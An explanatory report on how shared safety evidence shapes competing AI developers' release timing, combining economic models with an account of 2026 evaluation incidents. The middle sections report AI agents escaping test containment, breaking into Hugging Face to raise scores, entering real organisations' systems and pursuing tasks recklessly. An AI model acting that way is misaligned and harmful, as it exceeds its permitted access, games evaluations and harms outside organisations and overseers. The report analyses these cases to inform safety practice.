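# Whether shared information from deployment makes competing AI developers too cautious or too reckless

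## The question, the players and the two ways to err

Companies that build advanced AI systems have to decide when to release them without knowing for certain that they are safe. Each release also affects others. Other developers learn from it how such systems behave in use, and they may lose customers to it. If it goes badly wrong, it may harm competitors and members of the public who had no say in the decision. Economists have begun to work out how these side effects change the timing of releases. The familiar worry is that companies will race each other and release systems too early. They may also all wait too long, each hoping that another will go first and find out whether the technology is safe.

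In the simplest version, two developers each have one finished system that may be unsafe, and each chooses whether to release it now or wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model this choice over two periods. The probability of being unsafe, p, is the current belief that a system would cause a severe failure if its developer released it. Choi and colleagues set the profit from a safe system at 1 and measure everything else in that unit. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the period of its release, after which the developer withdraws it and the harm stops. This assumption, called reversible deployment, will not hold for every kind of failure.

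A developer that waits spends the first period testing. The test detects an unsafe system with probability β, the test precision, and never flags a safe one, so a bad result proves that the system is unsafe. A clean result only lowers the probability that it is unsafe, from p = 0.3 to about 0.18 if the test catches half of all unsafe systems.

Real developers have more than one rival and less clear-cut options, but they do diverge in this way. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its models over safety concerns, days after its rival Anthropic insisted that Anthropic's own safety measures made a slowdown unnecessary. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the split could put the two companies on different release schedules.

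### Why a release is also an experiment

Tests before release mostly look for failures that somebody has already thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases, the structured arguments with which a developer justifies a release, also cannot rule out unknown risks, and that relying on them may create a false sense of safety. The problem is harder for general-purpose systems because people use them in so many ways, and some failures will appear only in use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who accepts that some long-term risks are hard to imagine in advance and concludes that the only way to address them is "to ship product and learn".

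In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer can experiment by releasing its system to a limited group of users. The chance of learning something about the system's risks rises with the size of the group until it reaches certainty. They give Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example, and describe it as designed to generate information about risks before a wider release.

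The developer that runs the experiment bears at least part of the loss if it fails, but it cannot keep the result to itself. Customers and outside researchers see how a public system behaves, rivals can buy access and probe it, and a serious accident would be hard to hide. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less of it for others and nobody can shut others out. Information is a public good in Bolton and Harris's (1999) *Strategic Experimentation*, which models people who all face the same uncertain choice and can watch one another's trials. Choi and colleagues make a sharp distinction in which both developers see the outcome of a release, but only the developer that runs a test sees its result.

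Evidence about safety from one developer's deployment that also reaches its rivals is an information spillover. It gives each developer a reason to free-ride by delaying its own release to learn from a rival's. How much it learns depends on the correlation of risks, ρ, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the two developers' systems tend to be safe or unsafe together. Systems built with similar methods are likely to share flaws. If ρ were zero, a developer would learn nothing about its own system from the failure of the other.

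### Equilibrium and the two benchmarks

Each developer's best choice depends on what the other does, so a solution to the models is an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no developer would gain by changing only its own. Both releasing is an equilibrium if each earns more by releasing alongside its rival than by waiting while the rival releases. Both waiting is an equilibrium if neither would gain by releasing alone. One releasing while the other waits and watches can also be an equilibrium. Sometimes two of these equilibria are possible at once, and the outcome then depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

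An equilibrium isn't necessarily good for anyone, including the developers. Calling it too cautious or too reckless means comparing it with a better outcome, and the literature uses two such benchmarks.

The joint-profit benchmark is the set of releases that would maximise the developers' combined profit, as if a single owner of both companies decided which systems to release and when. This owner would sell to the same customers and face the same courts as the two rivals, so any gap between its choice and the equilibrium comes from rivalry alone. The benchmark is not a moral standard, however, because an owner who maximises profit has no reason to care about harm it does not have to pay for.

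The social-welfare benchmark is the set of releases that would maximise total benefit minus total harm, including those to users and bystanders. The two benchmarks would differ even if there were only one developer.

Choi and colleagues define the two errors separately for each benchmark. Entry, their word for release, is excessive when more developers release in the first period than under the benchmark, and insufficient when fewer do. This report calls excessive entry "too reckless" and insufficient entry "too cautious", and also uses those terms for releases that come earlier or later, respectively, than under the benchmark. A race to the bottom is the special case in which all developers release early although none would under the benchmark. This definition is narrower than the common use of the phrase for any competition that erodes safety.

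A one-period example that leaves out testing and learning for now shows that the benchmarks can disagree in either direction. A release brings the developer an expected profit of $(1-p) - pL$, where L is the developer's liability for a failure. Its expected value to society is $(1-p)(1+C) - pD$, where C is the benefit to users beyond what they pay and D is the total harm from a failure. The terms come from Choi and colleagues, but the figures that follow are invented.

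If p = 0.3, L = 1, C = 1 and D = 10, the developer expects to gain 0.4 from a release while society expects to lose 1.6. If the system is just as likely to be unsafe but L = 4, C = 3 and D = 5, the developer expects to lose 0.5 while society expects to gain 1.3. If developers in the first case held back, a study that used combined profit as its standard would find them too cautious, while one that used welfare would find that they had done the right thing.

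### What one release does to everyone else

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. A developer that weighs only its own profit ignores these effects, so it will release too rarely when they are good on balance and too readily when they are bad. A release has at least four externalities.

The evidence from a release helps rivals. A rival that sees a similar system fail can keep its own off the market, and one that sees a similar system succeed can go ahead with more confidence. The developer that went first isn't paid for either benefit, so this effect on its own leads to too few releases. Safety methods also spread between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that rivals can adopt technical safety innovations once a company has published them (Amodei, 2026). But a company can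 publish a method without releasing a system, so that benefit has less bearing on when to release.

Market share has the opposite effect. A developer that releases early keeps a share k of the market after its rival follows, and k may be more than half. This is the first-mover advantage. The rival loses as many customers as the early releaser gains, so the shift creates no value for the two developers combined or for society. Each developer still counts its own gain in full, which leads to too many early releases.

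Harm to others also leads to too much deployment. Users have some protection because they can refuse to buy a product they think will harm them, and the developer then loses the sale, but bystanders don't have that option. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, households decide whether to accept the risks of their own use, but they can't avoid the harm from other people's use, which grows with the number of users.

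A disaster can also harm the rivals of the developer that caused it. It might destroy the market for everyone, or lead to rules that bind careful and careless companies alike. The shared catastrophic cost, h, is the loss that a developer suffers from a severe failure, whichever developer caused it. It differs from the liability L in the example above, which only the developer of the failed system pays. Choi and colleagues' model has no h, and a rival's failure can even leave the surviving developer with the whole market.

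Finally, users of a safe system usually gain more from it than they pay. Because the developer cannot charge for all of that value, it gives the value too little weight and releases too few systems, or releases them too late. This value includes the benefits people lose when a release is delayed.

| Effect of a release on others | Error if the developer ignores it | What enters combined profit | What enters social welfare |
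|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about safety | Too few releases | The rival's gain | Everyone's gain |
| Market share taken from rivals | Too many releases | Nothing, since one developer's gain is the other's loss | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Harm from a severe failure | Too many releases | The developers' own losses | The whole harm |
| Benefits that users do not pay for | Too few releases | Nothing | The whole benefit |

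Two of the effects push towards too few releases and two towards too many, and the sign of their sum can change as beliefs about safety change. The expected harm to others grows with p, because it arises only when the system is unsafe. The users' gain and the contest for market share shrink as p rises, because both need a system that works. Evidence is worth most at intermediate values of p, because developers who are already sure that such systems are safe or dangerous would not change their plans after seeing a release. The effects also interact, since a developer that expects its rival to wait has different reasons to release from one that expects its rival to release too. The sum is hard to judge by intuition, so economists use models in which they can vary one quantity at a time.

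### Training, internal use and release

Release to outsiders, the decision considered so far, is one of at least three that a developer makes. The others are whether to train a system and whether to let its own staff and software use it. Anthropic treated the three separately in November 2026. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next frontier model, limited the full internal deployment of one frontier model until it had done more testing, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

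In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, especially for AI research, and never to release some of them. Release means giving outsiders any access, whether to a few chosen partners or to the general public.

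AI systems can cause harm before they are released. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to raise their scores. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

At this stage, harm spreads beyond the company more easily than evidence does. That break-in had outside victims and became news, but outsiders don't see most of what a company learns from using its own systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts the public scrutiny that follows an external release with the lack of outside accountability for internal use, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers and the public see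 too little to measure the risks. Stix and colleagues also warn that companies may cut back on external release to gain a competitive edge. Rivals would then get less evidence, but the danger from internal use would remain.

Models of AI competition place the risk at different stages. Choi and colleagues place it at commercial release, while Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, attach it to capability. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance, and disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm is ahead of a safety threshold that rises at its own steady pace. They express the danger as a hazard, the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A constant hazard of 2 per cent a year gives about an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe over ten years. The hazard is a different kind of quantity from p, which concerns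 a fixed fact about a system that a release can reveal.

Fudenberg and Koh also examine a variant in which internal capabilities earn profits and create risk only after a lag, when the firm deploys them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the danger arises when a developer achieves artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, whether or not anyone sells it.

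What counts as caution depends on the stage at which the risk arises. If the risk comes with release, a developer avoids the harm for as long as it waits to release. If the risk comes with capability, a finished system above the safety threshold keeps adding to the hazard even while unreleased, and delaying its release keeps the evidence and the benefits from everyone else.

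## What one developer's release tells the others about safety

A developer that waits while its rival releases can judge the safety of its own system from its own test result and from what happened to the rival's product. Choi and colleagues assume that it combines these two pieces of evidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule compares how likely the evidence would be if the system were unsafe with how likely it would be if the system were safe.

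### Updating the belief, step by step

The developer starts with the belief p that its system is unsafe. Since a safe system always passes the test and an unsafe one passes with probability 1 − β, the belief after a pass is

$$p_{\text{pass}} = \frac{p(1-\beta)}{1-\beta p}$$

where the denominator is the overall chance of passing. With p = 0.5 and β = 0.6, a pass lowers the belief to 0.29. A failed test is conclusive, so no good news about the rival can outweigh it.

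To bring in the rival's outcome, Choi and colleagues set the probability that both systems are unsafe at $p^2 + \rho p(1-p)$. The probability that the developer's own system is unsafe while the rival's is safe is $p(1-p)(1-\rho)$, which shrinks to nothing as ρ approaches 1. If the developer's system has passed its test and the rival then releases safely, the belief becomes

$$p_{\text{pass, rival safe}} = \frac{p(1-\rho)(1-\beta)}{(1-p)+\rho p+p(1-\rho)(1-\beta)}$$

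If the rival's system fails, it becomes

$$p_{\text{pass, rival fails}} = \frac{[p+\rho(1-p)](1-\beta)}{(1-p)(1-\rho)+[p+\rho(1-p)](1-\beta)}$$

For example, among 1,000 pairs of systems with p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, both systems are safe in 450 pairs and both are unsafe in another 450. Only the developer's own system is unsafe in 50 pairs, and only the rival's is unsafe in the other 50.

Suppose the developer's test comes back clean and the rival's release goes well. This evidence fits all 450 pairs in which both systems are safe. It also fits 20 of the 50 pairs in which only the developer's system is unsafe, because the test misses 40 per cent of unsafe systems. The developer's belief that its own system is unsafe is therefore 20 out of 470, or 0.04. If the rival's release fails instead, the evidence fits 180 of the 450 pairs in which both systems are unsafe and all 50 pairs in which only the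 rival's is unsafe. The belief is then 180 out of 230, or 0.78.

The table holds p at 0.5 and β at 0.6 and varies the correlation. In every row the developer's own system has passed its test.

| Correlation of risks (ρ) | Belief after the rival releases safely | Belief after the rival's system fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

When ρ is 0.4, a rival's failure leaves the developer's belief at 0.48, just below its starting value of 0.5, so the developer's own clean test still slightly outweighs the rival's accident. When ρ is 0.8, the accident far outweighs the test. Choi and colleagues show that the clean test outweighs the accident only if β is greater than $\rho/[p+\rho(1-p)]$. With p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, the test would have to catch about 89 per cent of unsafe systems for its result to outweigh the accident.

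A change in belief is useful to the developer only if it can change the developer's decision. If liability for a failure equals the profit from a safe system, releasing has a positive expected profit whenever p is below 0.5. A developer with a clean test has a p of 0.29, so it would release. If it waits, the rival's system has about a one-in-three chance of failing. A failure would raise p to 0.78, and the developer would then not release its own system. Choi and colleagues base their game of release timing, which a later section covers, on beliefs like these.

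### Why rival systems share flaws

Choi and colleagues attribute the correlation to homogenisation, the spread of the same few methods and base models across the industry. Companies build many AI products by adapting one of a small number of large general-purpose models, called foundation models, to particular tasks. A flaw in one foundation model can turn up in every product that uses it. The largest developers train their own, but they draw on overlapping collections of public text and use similar training methods. If a training method rewards a model for appearing to succeed, every company that uses it runs the same risk.

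A single value of ρ doesn't show which weaknesses two systems share. They might share nearly all the weaknesses that come from training and none that come from how each company runs its servers. The cause of a failure therefore matters as much as the fact that it happened. In the model, a developer sees only whether the rival's system was safe. A real developer that also learned the cause of an accident could check its own system for the same fault, or disregard the accident if it had nothing to do with its own methods.

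### What a release leaves unknown

Choi and colleagues assume that one period of deployment reveals for certain whether a system is safe, but some harms take longer to appear. Suppose we change their example so that only half of all unsafe systems fail in the first period. A first period without failure by the rival's system would then be another imperfect test, and would lower the developer's belief that its own system is unsafe from 0.29 to 0.19, instead of to 0.04.

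It is even harder to learn about rare disasters from a good safety record. Suppose a developer thinks a type of system is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 2 per cent annual risk of catastrophe. Six months without a catastrophe should hardly reassure the developer, because a system with that risk would get through six months 99 per cent of the time. The developer's probability that the system is dangerous should fall only from 0.5 to about 0.497, and even ten years without a catastrophe would lower it only to about 0.45.

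Deployment is much better at exposing common faults. If each use has an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering a fault, the fault has about a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in three million uses, and a popular product gets that much use quickly. A long record of ordinary use can therefore be strong evidence about everyday errors but weak evidence about the event people fear most.

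A rival's good record is also less informative when a developer is deciding about a model one generation later, with new abilities and different training. In the formulas, ρ is lower between generations than within one. If ρ drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the rival's safe release lowers the belief to 0.15 instead of 0.04.

Finally, information from a release improves safety only if some developer can act on it. A developer that can withdraw its failed system avoids the liability it would otherwise face in the second period, but Choi and colleagues note that the information is worth nothing to it if withdrawal is impossible. Rivals could still use the information to hold back their own products, unless the accident was a catastrophe that ended the industry or did worse. Learning from releases works best when a failure is serious enough to be noticed but still allows recovery.

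### The containment failures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI developers learned from one another's failures, although these happened in tests, not in commercial releases. The first to become public was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Their test environment had no direct internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

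According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start searching the records of its own tests two days later, on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic told the public on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure.

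The knowledge then spread through a shared supplier. All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several developers. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environments were connected, and neither company had realised. Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the other affected developers in late July. The dates suggest that a warning that began with OpenAI's disclosure reached Anthropic, Meta and Google within about ten days.

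The public found out more slowly. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed the incident on 5 August. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in mid-September, and only after a newspaper report, that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May. A Google vice president said the company had not disclosed the incident because "the model acted appropriately". The models had reportedly taken no information, apparently because they detected that they were in the wrong systems.

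Google's reasoning is partly persuasive, but it is also useful to know that a model recognised its mistake and stopped, particularly for a rival whose model carried on. The episode also weakens Choi and colleagues' assumption that everyone sees how a release turns out. In practice, a developer often decides for itself whether an event counts as a failure worth reporting, so other companies and the public can't safely assume that a developer that reports no failures has had none.

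### What the incidents had in common

Four leading developers lost control of models within months of one another. Constantin argues that this was largely due to one problem at one supplier, although it first looked like strong evidence of a flaw common to all advanced systems. That explanation fits the incidents in Irregular's environments, including one with OpenAI's models that was separate from the Hugging Face break-in. It doesn't fit the break-in, where the agents found their own way out.

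Developers that share a contractor can have correlated incidents for reasons unrelated to how they train their models. In one test scenario, a fictional company's name matched a real internet domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that the resulting incident involved a few of its customers, though models considered an attack in only a small fraction of runs. Models responded differently to such mix-ups. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued, while Gemini reportedly left without taking anything. Each incident was therefore strong evidence about the contractor's environment but weaker evidence about any other developer's model.

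Even so, the companies' models had something in common. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given a task that was impossible by mistake. Several of the Claude models likewise looked elsewhere when they could not reach their intended target. This suggests that other developers' models might also tend to pursue a task beyond its proper limits when there is no legitimate way to finish it.

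Understanding the incidents took longer than discovering them. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to give the model the right aims and restraint. In September, it withdrew that reading and said it now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers replayed parts of the most serious incident and made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took harmful actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A rival that had read only the July report might have checked its network connections without changing its model.

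Anthropic's September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed because it overlooked a set of records. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further case of similar severity. Although Anthropic is one of the world's best-equipped developers, it took seven months to discover what its own model had done, and did so only after a rival's accident.

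### How a rival's failure can improve a developer's own test

In the formulas above, a rival's failure changes the developer's belief but not its test. In practice, the developer can add the failure to its test. Anthropic built new tests from its own incidents and those of other companies, including one based on the Hugging Face break-in. It also added to its pre-release testing an exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits. Its earlier tests had never combined such an exercise with mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

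A developer can use a rival's accident to improve its own tests, which can substantially change its estimate of the risk. In the worked example, if the developer's system passes a test that catches 60 per cent of unsafe systems, the developer still puts the probability that its system is unsafe at 0.78 after a rival's failure. If the developer learns from the accident how to build a test that catches 90 per cent, and its system passes, that probability falls to 0.47. The accident is then more useful than the bad news alone would suggest, provided the developer knows enough about the cause to reproduce it.

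Anthropic's results also show how much a finding can change from one model to the next. In a simulated copy of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the copy.

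### Testing carries risks of its own

Choi and colleagues treat testing as a safe alternative to release. They assume that a developer that waits loses time and perhaps customers, but that its test harms nobody. That assumption failed in the 2026 incidents, where the tests themselves caused the damage.

Some tests may be more dangerous than a release. Anthropic had run its models without the filters and monitoring that protect its public products, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It reports that these safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Such a test is safe only if the test environment contains the model, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that developers can no longer guarantee this.

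Tighter containment can make tests less informative. Realistic tests are more likely to reveal dangerous behaviour, but they sometimes need a live internet connection, which exposes outsiders to whatever the model does. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, accepted that risk in one exercise by deliberately giving agents internet access and switching off their developers' filters. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, and no model escaped its test environment.

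Dangerous behaviour can also be too rare for a small test to find. In its first search, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If harmful runs occurred independently at that rate, a developer that checked 5,000 runs would have had about a four-in-five chance of finding none. The real odds would differ because four of the six runs came from the same exercise, but a small developer could easily have mistaken a clean result for proof that its models were safe.

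In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) warned about the risks of using unreleased models internally with reduced safeguards, even only for testing. A developer that delays release to run more tests may therefore reduce the risks of release but add to the risks of internal use. Several companies slowed down after the incidents, as a later section describes.

### How safety evidence travels between developers

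The most regular channel is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, test results and known faults. Anthropic's earlier system cards had described milder forms of the recklessness and slanted reasoning that appeared in the 2026 incidents, so attentive rivals had some warning. But they could not have learned from the cards how serious the problem was, because Anthropic's own audits before release had missed it.

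Developers also largely choose what to reveal in their system cards. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many developers disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify their claims. A rival may likewise learn that a model passed a test but not how often the test catches unsafe models, the β it needs to interpret the result.

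Incident reports fill some of the gaps between system cards. Anthropic published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis. It is also setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it will report and when.

Outside investigators can learn more than a company reports about itself, but only as much as the company allows. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an independent testing organisation, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. With so much material, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing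 important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. Earlier incidents during training were outside their remit.

METR has since asked for deeper investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly meets these needs. For an initial eight weeks, it gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

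Evidence from commercial deployment also reaches other developers through published reports and shared intelligence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how people tried to use Claude for cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and other harmful purposes between December 2025 and August 2026. The company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where it thought appropriate. Such evidence helps rivals that face the same attackers, but it concerns what people do with a system more than what the system might do unprompted.

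Public databases reach a wider audience but give less detail. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes an entry on Meta's case, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026). Short entries like this help people count incidents and notice patterns, but an engineer would need far more information to find the same fault in another system.

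Laws have begun to require some openness. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI places similar obligations on its signatories. A framework sets out how a company intends to manage risks, but it gives rivals little of the evidence that would change their estimate of p.

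The most informative evidence still depends heavily on companies' willingness to share it. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. A company that opens its records bears the cost and embarrassment, while its rivals can read the findings for free.

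## Why a developer may wait for others to release first

To see how much free-riding alone would hold back releases, suppose that developers don't compete. Each sells in its own country, and an accident hurts only the developer whose system failed. One developer's release then affects the others only through what they learn from it. A later section works through the model by Choi and colleagues, which adds competition for customers.

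### Experimenting while others watch

Economists call this problem strategic experimentation. Their standard example is a gambling machine with two arms, known as a two-armed bandit. The safe arm pays a known amount, but someone has to pull the risky arm to find out what it pays. A lone player will sometimes pull the risky arm even when it looks worse than the safe one, because the player can keep using it if it turns out well and stop if it doesn't. When several players have identical machines and can watch one another, each can also learn about the risky arm without pulling it.

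Bolton and Harris found two opposing effects when players can learn from each other's experiments. Players free-ride, because someone else's experiment can replace their own. But they also experiment more now to bring forward the evidence that others may produce later.

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) models players who learn about a risky option from each other's successes. In one example, oil companies explore a new region. The first big find proves that the region is worth drilling, while a long run of dry wells makes every company more pessimistic until they all give up. If players act only on their current belief about the risky option, they experiment less than a team that shared its profits would.

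Evidence about safety usually comes from accidents. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, adapt the model to this case. In their example, aircraft makers wanted to replace nickel-cadmium batteries with lighter lithium-ion ones. After lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350. In the model, the risky machines are either all good or all bad, and everyone sees every breakdown. A period without breakdowns therefore suggests that the machines are good, and the longer it lasts, the more willing everyone becomes to use them.

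### Three limits on release

A simple case of the accident model shows how much free-riding can matter. A released system earns its developer b a year. A safe system never has an accident, while an unsafe one averages μ accidents a year, each costing its developer c. An unsafe system loses money on average, so μc exceeds b. Developers discount future money at a rate r, and they all stop for good after the first accident anywhere, because it proves that all the systems are unsafe.

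Take a lone developer first. A safe system earns b for ever, which is worth b/r today. An unsafe system loses μc − b a year on average until its first accident, and the present value of that loss is (μc − b)/(r + μ). The developer releases if the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss:

$$(1-p)\,\frac{b}{r} \;\geq\; p\,\frac{\mu c-b}{r+\mu}$$

Rearranging gives what can be called the solo limit:

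$$\frac{p}{1-p} \;\leq\; \frac{b(r+\mu)}{r(\mu c-b)}$$

Suppose b = 1, μ = 0.5, c = 10 and r = 0.1. An unsafe system then has an accident every two years on average, and each accident costs ten years' profit. The right-hand side is 1.5, so a lone developer releases if p is at most 0.60. At p = 0.60, it expects to lose 2 a year at first, since it earns 1 and expects accidents to cost 3. It releases anyway because a safe system would keep earning forever, while an accident would soon reveal an unsafe one. A developer that considered only the current year would release only if p was at most 0.20.

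Now suppose that N developers act as a team and maximise their combined profit. If all of them release, the first accident comes N times as fast, and everyone stops sooner. Each developer's loss from an unsafe system falls to (μc − b)/(r + Nμ). The team limit is therefore the same formula with r + Nμ in place of r + μ:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \;\leq\; \frac{b(r+N\mu)}{r(\mu c-b)}$$

With three developers, the right-hand side is 4, so the team releases if p is at most 0.80. Sharing evidence makes a much riskier technology worth trying.

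Separate developers don't behave like this team. Suppose all N have released, and one of them considers withdrawing for a short time while the others carry on. If it stays, it earns b a year and expects to lose pμc a year to accidents. But an accident would also tell it to stop, which would save it the further losses of (μc − b)/(r + Nμ). It stays only if

$$b + p\mu\,\frac{\mu c-b}{r+N\mu} \;\geq\; p\mu c$$

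This gives the full-release limit, up to which every developer is willing to release alongside all the others:

$$p \;\leq\; \frac{b}{\mu c-\dfrac{\mu(\mu c-b)}{r+N\mu}}$$

In the example, stopping saves the developer 2.5, and the full-release limit is 0.27. An accident would also save each of the other two developers 2.5, but the developer ignores their savings when deciding whether to stay. If it counted them, its limit would equal the team's limit of 0.80, so free-riding accounts for the whole gap between 0.27 and 0.80.

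These limits match the thresholds that Keller and Rady derive, with b as the saving from using the new machine. *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016) gives the same three thresholds as odds.

Nobody outside the industry gains or loses in this example, so the joint-profit and social-welfare benchmarks are the same. Up to 0.27, all three developers release, as they should. Between 0.27 and 0.80, they are too cautious. Adding developers widens this range, because each one has more rivals to learn from and ignores the benefit of its own release to more of them. With ten developers, the team limit rises from 0.80 to 0.93 and the full-release limit falls from 0.27 to 0.22.

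### Between the limits

When p is 0.5, a developer would rather wait if it expected the other two to release fully, but would release alone if it expected them to stay out for good. Keller and Rady show that there is exactly one equilibrium in which all developers behave alike and act only on the current value of p. In the middle range, each makes a partial release, which for an AI developer could mean serving only some of its customers. At that size of release, each developer is indifferent between releasing a little more and a little less.

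The table applies their solution to the example. It counts a release to all of one developer's customers as 1.

| Probability of being unsafe (p) | Each of three separate developers | The three combined | One developer with nobody to watch | Team of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 1.87 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 1 | 3 |
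| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

At p = 0.5, the three developers together release less than a third of what a single developer would release on its own. They also learn more slowly. Without an accident, they take about two years and nine months to bring p down from 0.5 to 0.27, the level at which all of them release fully. A single developer would take two years, and the team about eight months.

Although the developers learn slowly, they are no worse off than they would be alone, because each bears less of the risk. At p = 0.5, the opportunity is worth 1.7 to a lone developer, 3.0 to each of the three separate developers and 3.75 to each member of the team. Free-riding therefore wastes only part of the benefit of shared evidence.

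It can also make a small amount of extra evidence harmful. Suppose a free public test moved p from 0.5 to either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal chances. Each developer's expected value would fall from 3.0 to 2.9, because the result would change how much the others released. Keller and Rady find that this can happen at any p for which developers release partially, although evidence that moves beliefs far enough is still valuable.

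Developers might take turns instead. With two developers and otherwise the same figures, the solo limit is still 0.60, the team limit is 0.73 and the full-release limit is 0.31. In one equilibrium, developer A is willing to release alone when p is as high as 0.72. If A has no accident, it withdraws once p falls to 0.62, and B releases alone until p reaches 0.31, when both release.

B, which waits at the start, does worse than A, which goes first. A's clean record lowers p only to the point where B breaks even by taking over, so B gains nothing from A's early risk. A then gets to watch B for the next two and a half years. A developer benefits from waiting only if someone else keeps experimenting until the technology looks good enough to use.

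*Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2021) cites a laboratory experiment by Hoelzemann and Klein on the version with good news, in which participants tended to take turns. It's hard to imagine a company doing something similar by withdrawing a successful product so that another can have its turn.

Hörner and colleagues also show that if players can threaten to stop experimenting when one of them shirks, they can overcome free-riding completely in some settings and partly in others. The earlier models leave out such threats because they assume that players respond only to the current belief, not to who held back. The threat works best when news arrives in small steps, since a large piece of good news would make everyone want to keep experimenting anyway. The analysis excludes news that arrives as accidents, so it doesn't settle how far threats would reduce free-riding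 among developers.

### When one release encourages another

The presence of others can also make a developer bolder than it would be alone. In the example, a lone developer stays out if p is above 0.60, but three developers that behave alike start small releases at about 0.66. This is called the encouragement effect. If a developer releases without an accident, everyone becomes more confident and the others release more. The first developer then learns from their releases, which makes its early risk more worthwhile.

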